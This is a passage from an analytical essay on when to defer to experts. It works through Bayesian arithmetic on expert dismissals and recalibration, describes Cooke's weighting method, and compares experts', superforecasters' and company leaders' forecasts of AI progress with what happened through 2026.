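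Whether to defer to an expert therefore depends on how their judgment compares with your own. A long list of mistakes is no reason to stop deferring if you expect your own unaided guesses to be worse. You can also limit the comparison to one subject. You might defer to a weather forecaster on whether to take an umbrella, but not on whether to throw out old bananas.

### Replacing your own reasons or adding to them

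The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks that an authority's belief should replace your own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. She calls this *preemption*, an idea she takes from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets out the main argument for preemption and then rejects it.

The argument assumes an authority who makes fewer mistakes than you do. If you give her opinion extra weight but sometimes stick to your own, you make mistakes at her rate when you follow her and at your own higher rate when you don't. So you would do best to follow her every time. Zagzebski compares this to experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. People tend to guess green about 75% of the time, so they are right in 62.5% of cases. Rats choose green every time and are right in 75%.

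Lackey replies that you could match the rats' score without setting your own reasons aside, by treating the authority's word as evidence strong enough to outweigh them. You could beat the rats by following the authority except when you know she is wrong. Zagzebski accepts that a patient may refuse if a doctor tells him to take 4,000 pills an hour. But the patient can see that this is outrageous only by using the background knowledge that preemption requires him to set aside. Preemption also gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, and someone who has relied on it for years has little to fall back on if the authority turns out to be unreliable. Lackey concludes that experts are advisers. Jurors already treat expert witnesses this way, weighing their testimony with the other evidence.

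A defender of preemption can answer that Lackey's exceptions help only if you can tell when the authority is wrong, and that if you can do so reliably, the authority isn't your superior on those questions. This is a fair reply about subtle errors but not about the 4,000 pills. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower version of preemption that lets people rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, argues that only a weaker kind of deference than Zagzebski's is appropriate in court, or wherever people must be able to publicly justify relying on experts.

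A calculation suggests that each side is partly right. Suppose an expert answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, you answer 70% correctly, and your mistakes are independent of hers. You will disagree on 34% of questions. She will be right on 27% of all questions and you on 7%, so you should side with her whenever you disagree, as Zagzebski recommends. But you should be only 79% confident in those answers, and 95% confident when you both agree. If you set your own view aside, you will be 90% confident in both cases. You will still choose the best answer, but your confidence will be wrong, which matters if you are deciding how much to spend on insurance.

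The effect of a famous failure also depends on whether we treat an expert as an authority or treat the expert's word as evidence. On Zagzebski's view, an expert's record matters for deciding whether to treat the expert as an authority, so one more mistake usually changes nothing, though it can be enough to reverse that decision. If the expert's word is evidence, each mistake can reduce its weight a little.

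### Arguments that you can check yourself

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) that an expert's reputation matters much less once you have her argument. If a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks without explaining it, you can reasonably give the geologist's statement a 90% probability of being true and the boy's 10%. But if two people make surprising claims about physics, and one gives a detailed argument with references while the other's argument depends on several leaps of faith, you can judge the claims by the arguments.

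Yudkowsky explains that authority is only indirect evidence of truth. Experts tend to believe claims that have good arguments, and such claims tend to be true. Once you know exactly how good the argument is, the expert's belief provides no further evidence. In symbols, P(H | argument, authority) = P(H | argument).

An expert's past failures matter only to the extent that you have to take her word for a claim. If a computer has checked every step of a proof, it doesn't matter how many wrong proofs its author has published. The same is true of Yudkowsky, whose record is the subject of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

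However, listeners can rarely assess an argument fully. A specialist may know of a counterargument that never occurred to the listener, in which case the specialist's agreement or disagreement is still evidence. Goldman's point about statements that only specialists can check also applies here, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with him that novices have little prospect of settling an expert dispute for themselves. Whether a novice finds an argument convincing depends both on the argument and on how easily she is convinced.

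Most disputes about AI mix the two kinds of claim. If a sceptic says that a model failed a test, anyone can rerun the test. But if she adds that no similar model will ever pass, her listeners may have to rely partly on her judgment, in which case they need to know her track record.

### How far a dismissal should move you

Suppose 10% of claims of some kind are true. An expert dismisses 90% of the false ones (her correct dismissal rate) and 30% of the true ones (her false dismissal rate). Out of 1,000 claims, 100 are true and she dismisses 30 of them. The other 900 are false and she dismisses 810. So 30 of the 840 claims she dismisses are true, and a listener's credence in a claim should fall from 10% to 3.6% when she dismisses it.

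In general, if b is the base rate, f the false dismissal rate and c the correct dismissal rate, the credence after a dismissal is

b × f ÷ (b × f + (1 − b) × c)

Now suppose the expert is much worse at recognising true claims and dismisses 70% of them. She then dismisses 70 true claims and 810 false ones, so a dismissal lowers the listener's credence to 8.0%. This expert has missed most of the breakthroughs in her field, but her dismissal is still weak evidence that a claim is false.

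The next table keeps the base rate at 10% and the correct dismissal rate at 90%:

| False dismissal rate | Credence after she dismisses a claim | Credence after she accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6% | 44% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 70% | 8.0% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 11% | 0% |

Her verdicts become worthless only if she dismisses true claims as often as false ones, 90% of the time. Even if she dismissed every true claim, her dismissal would raise the listener's credence by only one percentage point, because she also dismisses nearly all false claims.

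The last column shows that when the false dismissal rate rises from 30% to 70%, an acceptance raises the credence only to 25% instead of 44%. A dismissal still leaves it below 10%. When an expert misses most true claims, true claims make up a smaller share of those she accepts. Her false dismissals, which people cite as a reason to ignore her when she rejects a claim, are therefore also a reason to give her less weight when she accepts one.

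Famous failures to foresee something are all true claims that experts rejected, so they are evidence only about the false dismissal rate, the share of true claims that experts reject. An expert who rejects 70% of true claims might dismiss a claim that a listener gives a 10% chance of being true. If she rejects 99% of false claims, her dismissal lowers the listener's credence to 7.3%. If she rejects only 50% of false claims, her dismissal raises it to 13.5%, though her list of blunders could be the same in both cases.

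### Learning the rate from a few misses

Nobody knows an expert's false dismissal rate exactly, so a listener has to start with an estimate and revise it. Suppose she starts at 30% and holds that estimate as firmly as if she had already seen the expert judge ten true claims and dismiss three. (Statisticians would describe her starting estimate as a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 7.) If the expert then judges four more true claims and dismisses all four, the estimate rises to (3 + 4) ÷ (10 + 4), or 50%.

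That large change in the rate should only slightly change the listener's credence in the next claim the expert dismisses. If 10% of all claims are true and the expert dismisses 90% of the false ones, the listener's credence should be 5.8% instead of 3.6%.

The calculation assumes that the four misses were the only true claims the expert judged in that time. If she judged twelve and accepted the other eight, the estimate becomes (3 + 4) ÷ (10 + 12), or 32%, so it hardly changes. A listener who knows only about the four misses will wrongly estimate 50%.

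It also assumes that the misses were independent. Suppose a critic said that language models would never translate well, write working programs, pass professional exams or prove theorems, always on the grounds that they can only repeat text they have seen. If all four claims failed because that premise was false, they are closer to one mistake than to four. Counting them as one case gives (3 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1), or 36%, and the credence after the next dismissal rises only to 4.3%.

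Most sets of misses fall in between. By a rough rule from survey statistics, n cases with correlation r count as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the four misses count as 1.6 and the estimated rate is about 40%. The listener has to judge the correlation, but leaving it out means assuming it is zero.

A listener needs to know why an expert was wrong as well as how often, because misses that are counted as one may still matter just as much to some future claims. If the critic's next dismissal rests on the same premise, the listener has direct evidence against that premise and should give the dismissal very little weight. If it rests on something else, such as the cost of electricity, the old mistake is only mild evidence about the critic's judgment.

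The same goes for misses by different people. Four researchers who dismissed an idea because they had all read the same critique don't show that their field makes four times as many mistakes.

### Lower weight, recalibration or another adviser

A listener who decides that an expert's record is poor has three options. She can give the expert less weight, which keeps her credence closer to where it started. She can recalibrate, by working out what the expert's figures have meant in the past and using that instead. Or she can find a better expert. People who argue from famous failures usually give the expert less weight without considering the other two options.

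*Local Trust*, an essay explaining the work of Dorst and colleagues, gives an example of a biased expert who still deserves trust. Alice is an excellent weather forecaster who only ever gives rain a chance of 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. You think rain has a 40% chance, and you know she is slightly overconfident when she says 75%, so when she gives that forecast, you move to 70%. If you had to choose in advance, you would still rather let her bet for you than bet on your own 40%, whatever the stakes. It would be best to bet on your corrected figure of 70%.

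A reply in the discussion below the essay gives a more extreme case. You start at a 50% chance of rain, and the forecaster always says 60% or 40%. It always rains when she says 60% and never when she says 40%. Her probabilities are far too cautious, so she is badly calibrated. If you gave her half weight, you would move to 55% on hearing 60%, but you should move to 100%.

The remedies can also be compared on a whole record. Suppose an expert has judged 90 claims, of which 27 came true. She gave 60 of them a 5% chance, and nine of those came true. She gave the other 30 a 40% chance, and 18 of those came true. She put every claim below 50%, so all 27 true ones could appear on a list of things she failed to foresee. Someone who used her figures in different ways would have got these Brier scores, where lower is better:

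| What the listener does | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Ignores her and says 30% every time | 0.210 |
| Averages her figure with 30% | 0.186 |
| Uses her figures unchanged | 0.185 |
| Reads her 5% as 15% and her 40% as 60% | 0.165 |

Giving her less weight doesn't help overall. It corrects her 5% forecasts, which were too low, but it pulls her 40% forecasts down towards 30% when they should have gone up to 60%. Recalibration helps because she is consistently too sceptical but can still tell likely claims from unlikely ones.

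Recalibration would probably help a little less on future claims than the table shows, because the listener tested the correction on the same claims she used to work it out. Recalibration also needs enough cases. Nine successes out of 60 would be unlikely if each claim really had a 5% chance, but one success out of three is too little evidence for a correction. The bias must be stable too. An expert may become more cautious after a famous embarrassment, and a listener who keeps applying the old correction will then overcorrect.

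An expert's judgment deserves less weight when her errors follow no pattern. If the claims she calls unlikely come true almost as often as those she calls likely, her forecasts contain too little information for any correction to help much, and the listener should stay near the base rate.

One adviser can be more informative when dismissing a claim, and another when accepting one. Suppose an expert dismisses 90% of false claims and 70% of true ones, while a rival dismisses 60% of false claims and 30% of true ones. If 10% of claims are true, a dismissal by the expert lowers a listener's credence in a claim from 10% to 8.0%, and a dismissal by the rival lowers it to 5.3%. An acceptance by the expert raises it to 25%, compared with 16% for the rival. A listener who can hear both should use both, as long as one isn't copying the other.

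### Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known formal procedure for turning experts' records into weights, and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Researchers have used it to assess risks such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents. It tests the experts before anyone relies on them, in these steps:

1. The organisers write questions from the experts' own field, often about ten, whose answers they know or soon will but the experts don't.
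2. For each question, every expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the answer is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest.
3. The organisers measure her calibration. Over many questions, 5% of the answers should fall below her lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above her highest.
4. They also measure how informative she is, which depends on how narrow her ranges are.
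5. They multiply the two scores to get her weight, and give a weight of zero to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff.
6. They use the weights to average the experts' answers to the questions whose answers nobody knows.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose two experts each answer 20 test questions. For the first, two of the true answers fall below her lowest number, eight and nine fall in her two middle ranges, and one falls above her highest number. She scores about 0.83. The second is overconfident, with four true answers below, six in each middle range and four above. She scores about 0.006, even though 12 of the 20 fall within her ranges. Informativeness varies much less between experts, so the weight depends mostly on calibration, and a common cutoff of 0.05 would exclude the second expert.

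In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke compared Cooke's method with the obvious alternative, giving all the experts equal weight, using 33 studies carried out since 2006. Cooke's method did better in all but one study on the questions used to set the weights, but that is an easy test. They then set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Cooke's method did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Its ranges were less well calibrated than those from equal weighting, but about twice as informative.

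A later analysis by Cooke and two colleagues covered 530 experts and 580 test questions. When they randomly shuffled the answers to each question among members of the same panel, the members' performance differed much less. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others, and equal weighting ignores this.

Robert Clemen had reached a less favourable result in 2008. He left out one question at a time, predicted it from the others, and found that Cooke's method did better in nine of 14 studies. Chance alone would produce a result that good about one time in five. Cooke answered that this test is biased against his method. When a question is left out, the experts who did worst on it are given more weight, and the method then relies on them to predict that question. That is a good objection, and the later tests are larger, but Cooke took part in both of the studies cited here that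 favour his method.

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that the weights help only if skill on the test questions carries over to the questions that matter, and they doubted that there was enough evidence to prefer unequal weights. This is a serious problem for long-range forecasts about AI. Organisers can easily test experts on next month's benchmark results, but good scores there may be poor evidence of who can foresee the 2040s.

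Cooke's method also uses only one of the three remedies in full. It changes how much weight each expert gets but doesn't correct her estimates. An expert whose estimates are always too low by the same amount will get little or no weight, although a simple correction might make her the most useful member of the panel.

### Do experts' errors run one way?

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed what amounts to a rule for recalibrating scientists' claims. According to his first law, a "distinguished but elderly" scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. Clarke's examples include Simon Newcomb on flying machines and Ernest Rutherford on atomic energy.

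The law can hold only where the base rate is high. If most of the things a scientist calls impossible are possible, and so are nearly all the things he calls possible, then most of the things people ask him about must be possible. The law therefore can't hold in a field where only 10% of claims are true. Even its second half alone would require him to dismiss true claims at more than nine times the rate of false ones. Since he can't dismiss more than 100% of the true claims, he would have to dismiss fewer than about 11% of the false ones, so he would be unlikely to have a reputation for scepticism.

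The law seems more plausible than this because a claim that something is possible has no deadline. Waiting can't prove such a claim wrong, but it can disprove a claim that something is impossible, and can never confirm one. Outside mathematics, where people can prove that something can't be done, nearly all the errors that time reveals will be mistaken claims of impossibility, even if scientists wrongly call things possible just as often.

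Deadlines remove this asymmetry, and experts' dated forecasts err in both directions. Philip Tetlock's political experts were overconfident both when they called events certain and when they called them impossible, and Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener expected more innovations by 2000 than occurred. Tetlock's figures support raising the probability of an event that experts call impossible from roughly 0% to 15%, whereas Clarke's law would require raising it to well over 50%.

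The part about age also has little support. David Hull and two colleagues studied how British scientists responded to Darwin's theory of evolution in the ten years after 1859 and found that age explained less than 10% of the variation in who accepted it.

Isaac Asimov later added an exception to Clarke's law. He wrote that if the public rallies with great fervour to an idea that distinguished elderly scientists have denounced, the scientists are probably right. Asimov was in effect assuming that ideas are less often right when they become popular without specialists' support. But this exception makes Clarke's law of little use in disputes over AI, where both the hopes and the fears that some experts dismiss have plenty of public support. A listener who wants to shift AI experts' estimates up or down needs to know which way their dated forecasts about AI have missed, and by how much.

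## What the scored record of AI capability forecasts shows

For many years the main record of AI forecasts was a database of 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed it in 2012 and found that more than a third of the predictors expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they wrote. They also reported that experts' predictions were much like non-experts', but AI Impacts later traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

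Human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2012, so every prediction in the database whose date had passed was too early, and none could yet be shown to be too late. Measuring whether experts tend to overestimate or underestimate progress requires questions on which they can err in either direction, such as what score the best model will reach on a test by the end of next year.

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest with questions of this kind. One was about MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. Forecasters expected the best model to solve 12.7% of them by mid-2022, but it solved 50.3%. Language models kept surprising machine-learning researchers and most other people through 2022 and 2023, according to an essay that the journalist Kelsey Piper co-wrote at the time.

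### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The others were *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025, and the Institute scored these in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four results in AI:

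| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Giving 21% to what happened isn't a failure in itself. If these figures are the chances of doing at least as well as AI did, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would give less than 25% a quarter of the time. But a calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50%, and all of these are lower. If the four results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would give all of them 20.1% or less, as the superforecasters did, about once in 600 tries. The experts gave all four 43.5% or less, which a calibrated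 forecaster would do about once in 28 tries.

The tournament's participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

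In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters. That made them more accurate about AI, where progress beat expectations, and less accurate about climate technology, where it fell short. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate participant groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. The AI experts may therefore have had no special foresight, only the usual optimism of people who work on a technology.

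Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI tests. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but even it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

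### A survey of people who expected fast progress

At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked people to forecast how AI would change by the end of the year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the forecasters heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and they were not a typical sample of experts. 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

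| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with checkable answers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
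| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters predicted scores on RE-Bench and FrontierMath well, but their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 percentage points too high. Scores on that test stalled, although some had argued that scores climb quickly to a test's ceiling once models start doing well. The forecasters' largest miss on a test was on Cybench. Many of them thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, so they were partly predicting the companies' behaviour rather than the models' ability.

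Revenue was nearly double the forecast. The forecast was too low partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic were already at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have turned $6.4 billion into about $22 billion. The old figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the forecast's shortfall, and the rest came from faster growth than the typical forecaster expected.

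Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangerous abilities. The median forecast was 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much.

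Forecasters who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better at predicting a year of fast progress than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Whether someone's long-range date is early or late is therefore poor evidence of how well they will forecast next year's test scores.

### The LEAP panel

The best evidence about the experts whom governments and journalists usually consult comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel recruited 339 highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). They have answered monthly surveys since June 2025, and superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

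| Question | When LEAP asked | Median expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Summer 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | Summer 2025 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, 2026 | November to December 2025 | 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
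| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | August to September 2025 | 10% | It did in September 2026 |

The forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was slightly off. The typical expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 41%, so the result was within the range most of them considered likely. The 94% score comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025. A score of 94% is far above the panel's forecast for 2027, and the typical expert gave only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030.

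In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the models that existed then could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. Like Ernest Rutherford's remark about proton beams, this was a claim about existing methods, so the later scores don't refute it. But a reader who took it as a limit on the next year's models would have been badly wrong.

The result on programming problems is less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the set then in use had only 15 problems. When LEAP asked the question, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five (33%), two of which no AI had solved before. Todd puts the score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The two figures may refer to different sets, since the site keeps changing its problems,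 but the median expert had expected only 33% by the end of 2030.

The software forecast is about *time horizon*, a measure developed by the research organisation METR that ranks tasks by how long they take a human expert. When LEAP began its survey on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. According to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. In under three weeks, the measured horizon had grown by most of the amount that the panel expected by December.

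Even forecasters with good records underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour tasks half the time. The task length AI could complete half the time was then about five hours. By early March, METR's estimate had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative. METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest models, so the 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Her change of mind is informative, but the estimate alone could not show that her forecast had failed.

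Not every apparent underestimate is well supported. Todd reports that most forecasters expected people to do 4% of their work with AI's help by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues explain that the survey gave panelists a starting figure of 2% for November 2024, from a study whose estimate was later revised to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. That revised range for 2024 already includes 5.7%, so use may not have grown faster than the panel expected.

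One much-quoted LEAP result can't be scored as a probability. The survey asked experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress in 2030, but Murphy and colleagues write that the average expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress by then. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if she expected that share of the panel to choose "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed this out.

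### The Millennium problems

In August and September 2025, 277 of LEAP's experts gave a median chance of 10% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures.

AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem within a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the proof and included a computer-checkable version in the programming language Lean. The Clay Mathematics Institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system settled the two that amount to a disproof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote that "working with Claude" he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous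 problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day, according to Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

AI researchers had expected to wait much longer. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054. If the researchers thought the chance of success was the same every year, that median implies a chance of about 4% by September 2026.

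Small changes in the wording of these surveys can move the answers by decades. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2047, but when it asked about automating every occupation, the median was 2116. Forecasts about narrower tasks are easier to check, and some were too late while others were too early. In 2016 researchers gave even odds that AI would write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, and chatbots could do this about three years earlier. They also gave even odds that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but no robot could.

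LEAP's 10% partly reflects the prize's rules. At least two years must pass between publishing a solution and receiving the prize, and many panelists with low forecasts said this made an award by 2027 or even 2030 almost impossible, regardless of what AI could do. Their forecasts may understate how capable they expected AI to be. But other panelists argued that the problems needed deep new concepts that current kinds of AI could not produce. The proofs have refuted that argument, whether or not the Clay Institute awards the prize.

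The panelists also trusted different authorities. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and would need a year or a year and a half. People later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Panelists with high forecasts often cited this, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed what companies say. One expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. OpenAI's proof came about 20 months after Hassabis spoke. Panelists who discounted his claim because he runs an AI company ignored useful evidence, although he was describing his own team's project and a different company finished first.

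Some people who worked on the winning system did not foresee its success either. OpenAI gave its model all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September 2026, a week before announcing the Navier-Stokes proof. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

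In two public disputes about AI's progress in mathematics, the skeptic was wrong. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025, unaided and at a cost comparable to human experts'. Litt, who was to judge the papers himself, offered odds of 3 to 1, which make sense only for someone who puts AI's chance below 25%. He has lost, years before the deadline. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics, in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

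Marcus's mistake should count more than Litt's. We can learn little about Litt's calibration from one lost bet, but Marcus's phrase "pure fantasy" suggests he put the chance at 1% or less. If he meant 1%, the result favours LEAP's median expert over him by 10 to 1, though the two were not answering exactly the same question. Schmidt deserves credit for being right, but one correct bold call is not enough to show that he is a reliable forecaster.

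### What company leaders predicted

Todd concludes that AI company leaders were almost the only group to expect too much, and only by a little. He writes that when they said something would happen in six months, a listener would have done well to assume six to 18 months. This rule recalibrates their forecasts by multiplying the predicted wait by one to three.

Todd's rule is hard to test because few of their forecasts are precise and have reached their deadlines. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) concluded that this had not happened by September 2025. Todd's rule would extend the deadline to September 2026, but whether Amodei was right by then would still depend on whose code he meant, because AI's share of code reaches 90% much sooner at AI companies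 than it does overall.

The AI Forecast Ledger also records a miss for Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Altman wrote only that they "may" do so, and agents did start working in some companies that year. The prediction was too vague to be a clear failure or to be much use to a business planning its hiring.

The boldest forecasts have not yet been resolved. In January 2025 Amodei said AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Altman said the same month that human-level general AI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years. Todd notes that, as he and most other forecasters expected, AI had no large effect on employment or economic output by October 2026.

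### Which way the errors ran

Experts and superforecasters mostly underestimated AI's progress on test scores and mathematics, and their longer-range forecasts were often further off. LEAP's median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by the end of 2030, about five and a half years after the survey. AI passed that score within about 15 months, more than four times as fast as forecast. That ratio comes from one test, so it doesn't justify rescaling every date an expert gives.

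The main detailed forecast to overestimate the pace of progress was *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass humans. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July. Todd, citing a later update, gives 70–90%. Yet even this scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

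Success on tests can also make AI look more useful than it is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons derived from test scores with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the test-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

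Naam's figures don't make the forecasts of low test scores any more accurate, because those forecasts were about the tests themselves. But the figures are evidence against assuming that a model can do at work whatever it can do on a test. Real projects have unclear goals and depend on other people, while tests usually have neat tasks and automatic scoring. Practical effects don't always lag behind expectations, though. Forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, although they overestimated how worried the public would become.

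A listener therefore has good reason to raise experts' short-range forecasts of scores on tests with checkable answers, but much less reason to raise their forecasts about household robots, employment or public opinion.

### How many separate mistakes

The underestimates stem from a smaller number of separate mistakes. MATH, Olympiad gold, FrontierMath, the Millennium problems and Litt's bet all concern mathematics, where a computer can check many answers and developers can use those checks to train models. Someone who didn't expect this kind of training to work so well would have underestimated progress on nearly all of them.

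Todd offers a similar explanation of his own errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or slow to the older trend, and he often guessed halfway between the two trends. The faster trend continued, so one wrong guess made many of his forecasts too low. He also misread early scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%, but he treated it as more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

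If the 2022 tournament's four AI results are treated as independent, they favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the four results carry only as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio falls to about 5 to 1.

There were arguably three main surprises: how quickly language models improved up to 2023, how much faster they improved from 2024, and how much money they earned. Someone else might count two or five. Even so, these surprises suggest that experts tend to underestimate how well AI will do on tests, particularly since they kept doing so after earlier misses. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts raised their estimates of AI's eventual importance, but their forecast for software tasks in the spring survey was nearly out of date before the survey closed.

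### Whether experts beat the alternatives

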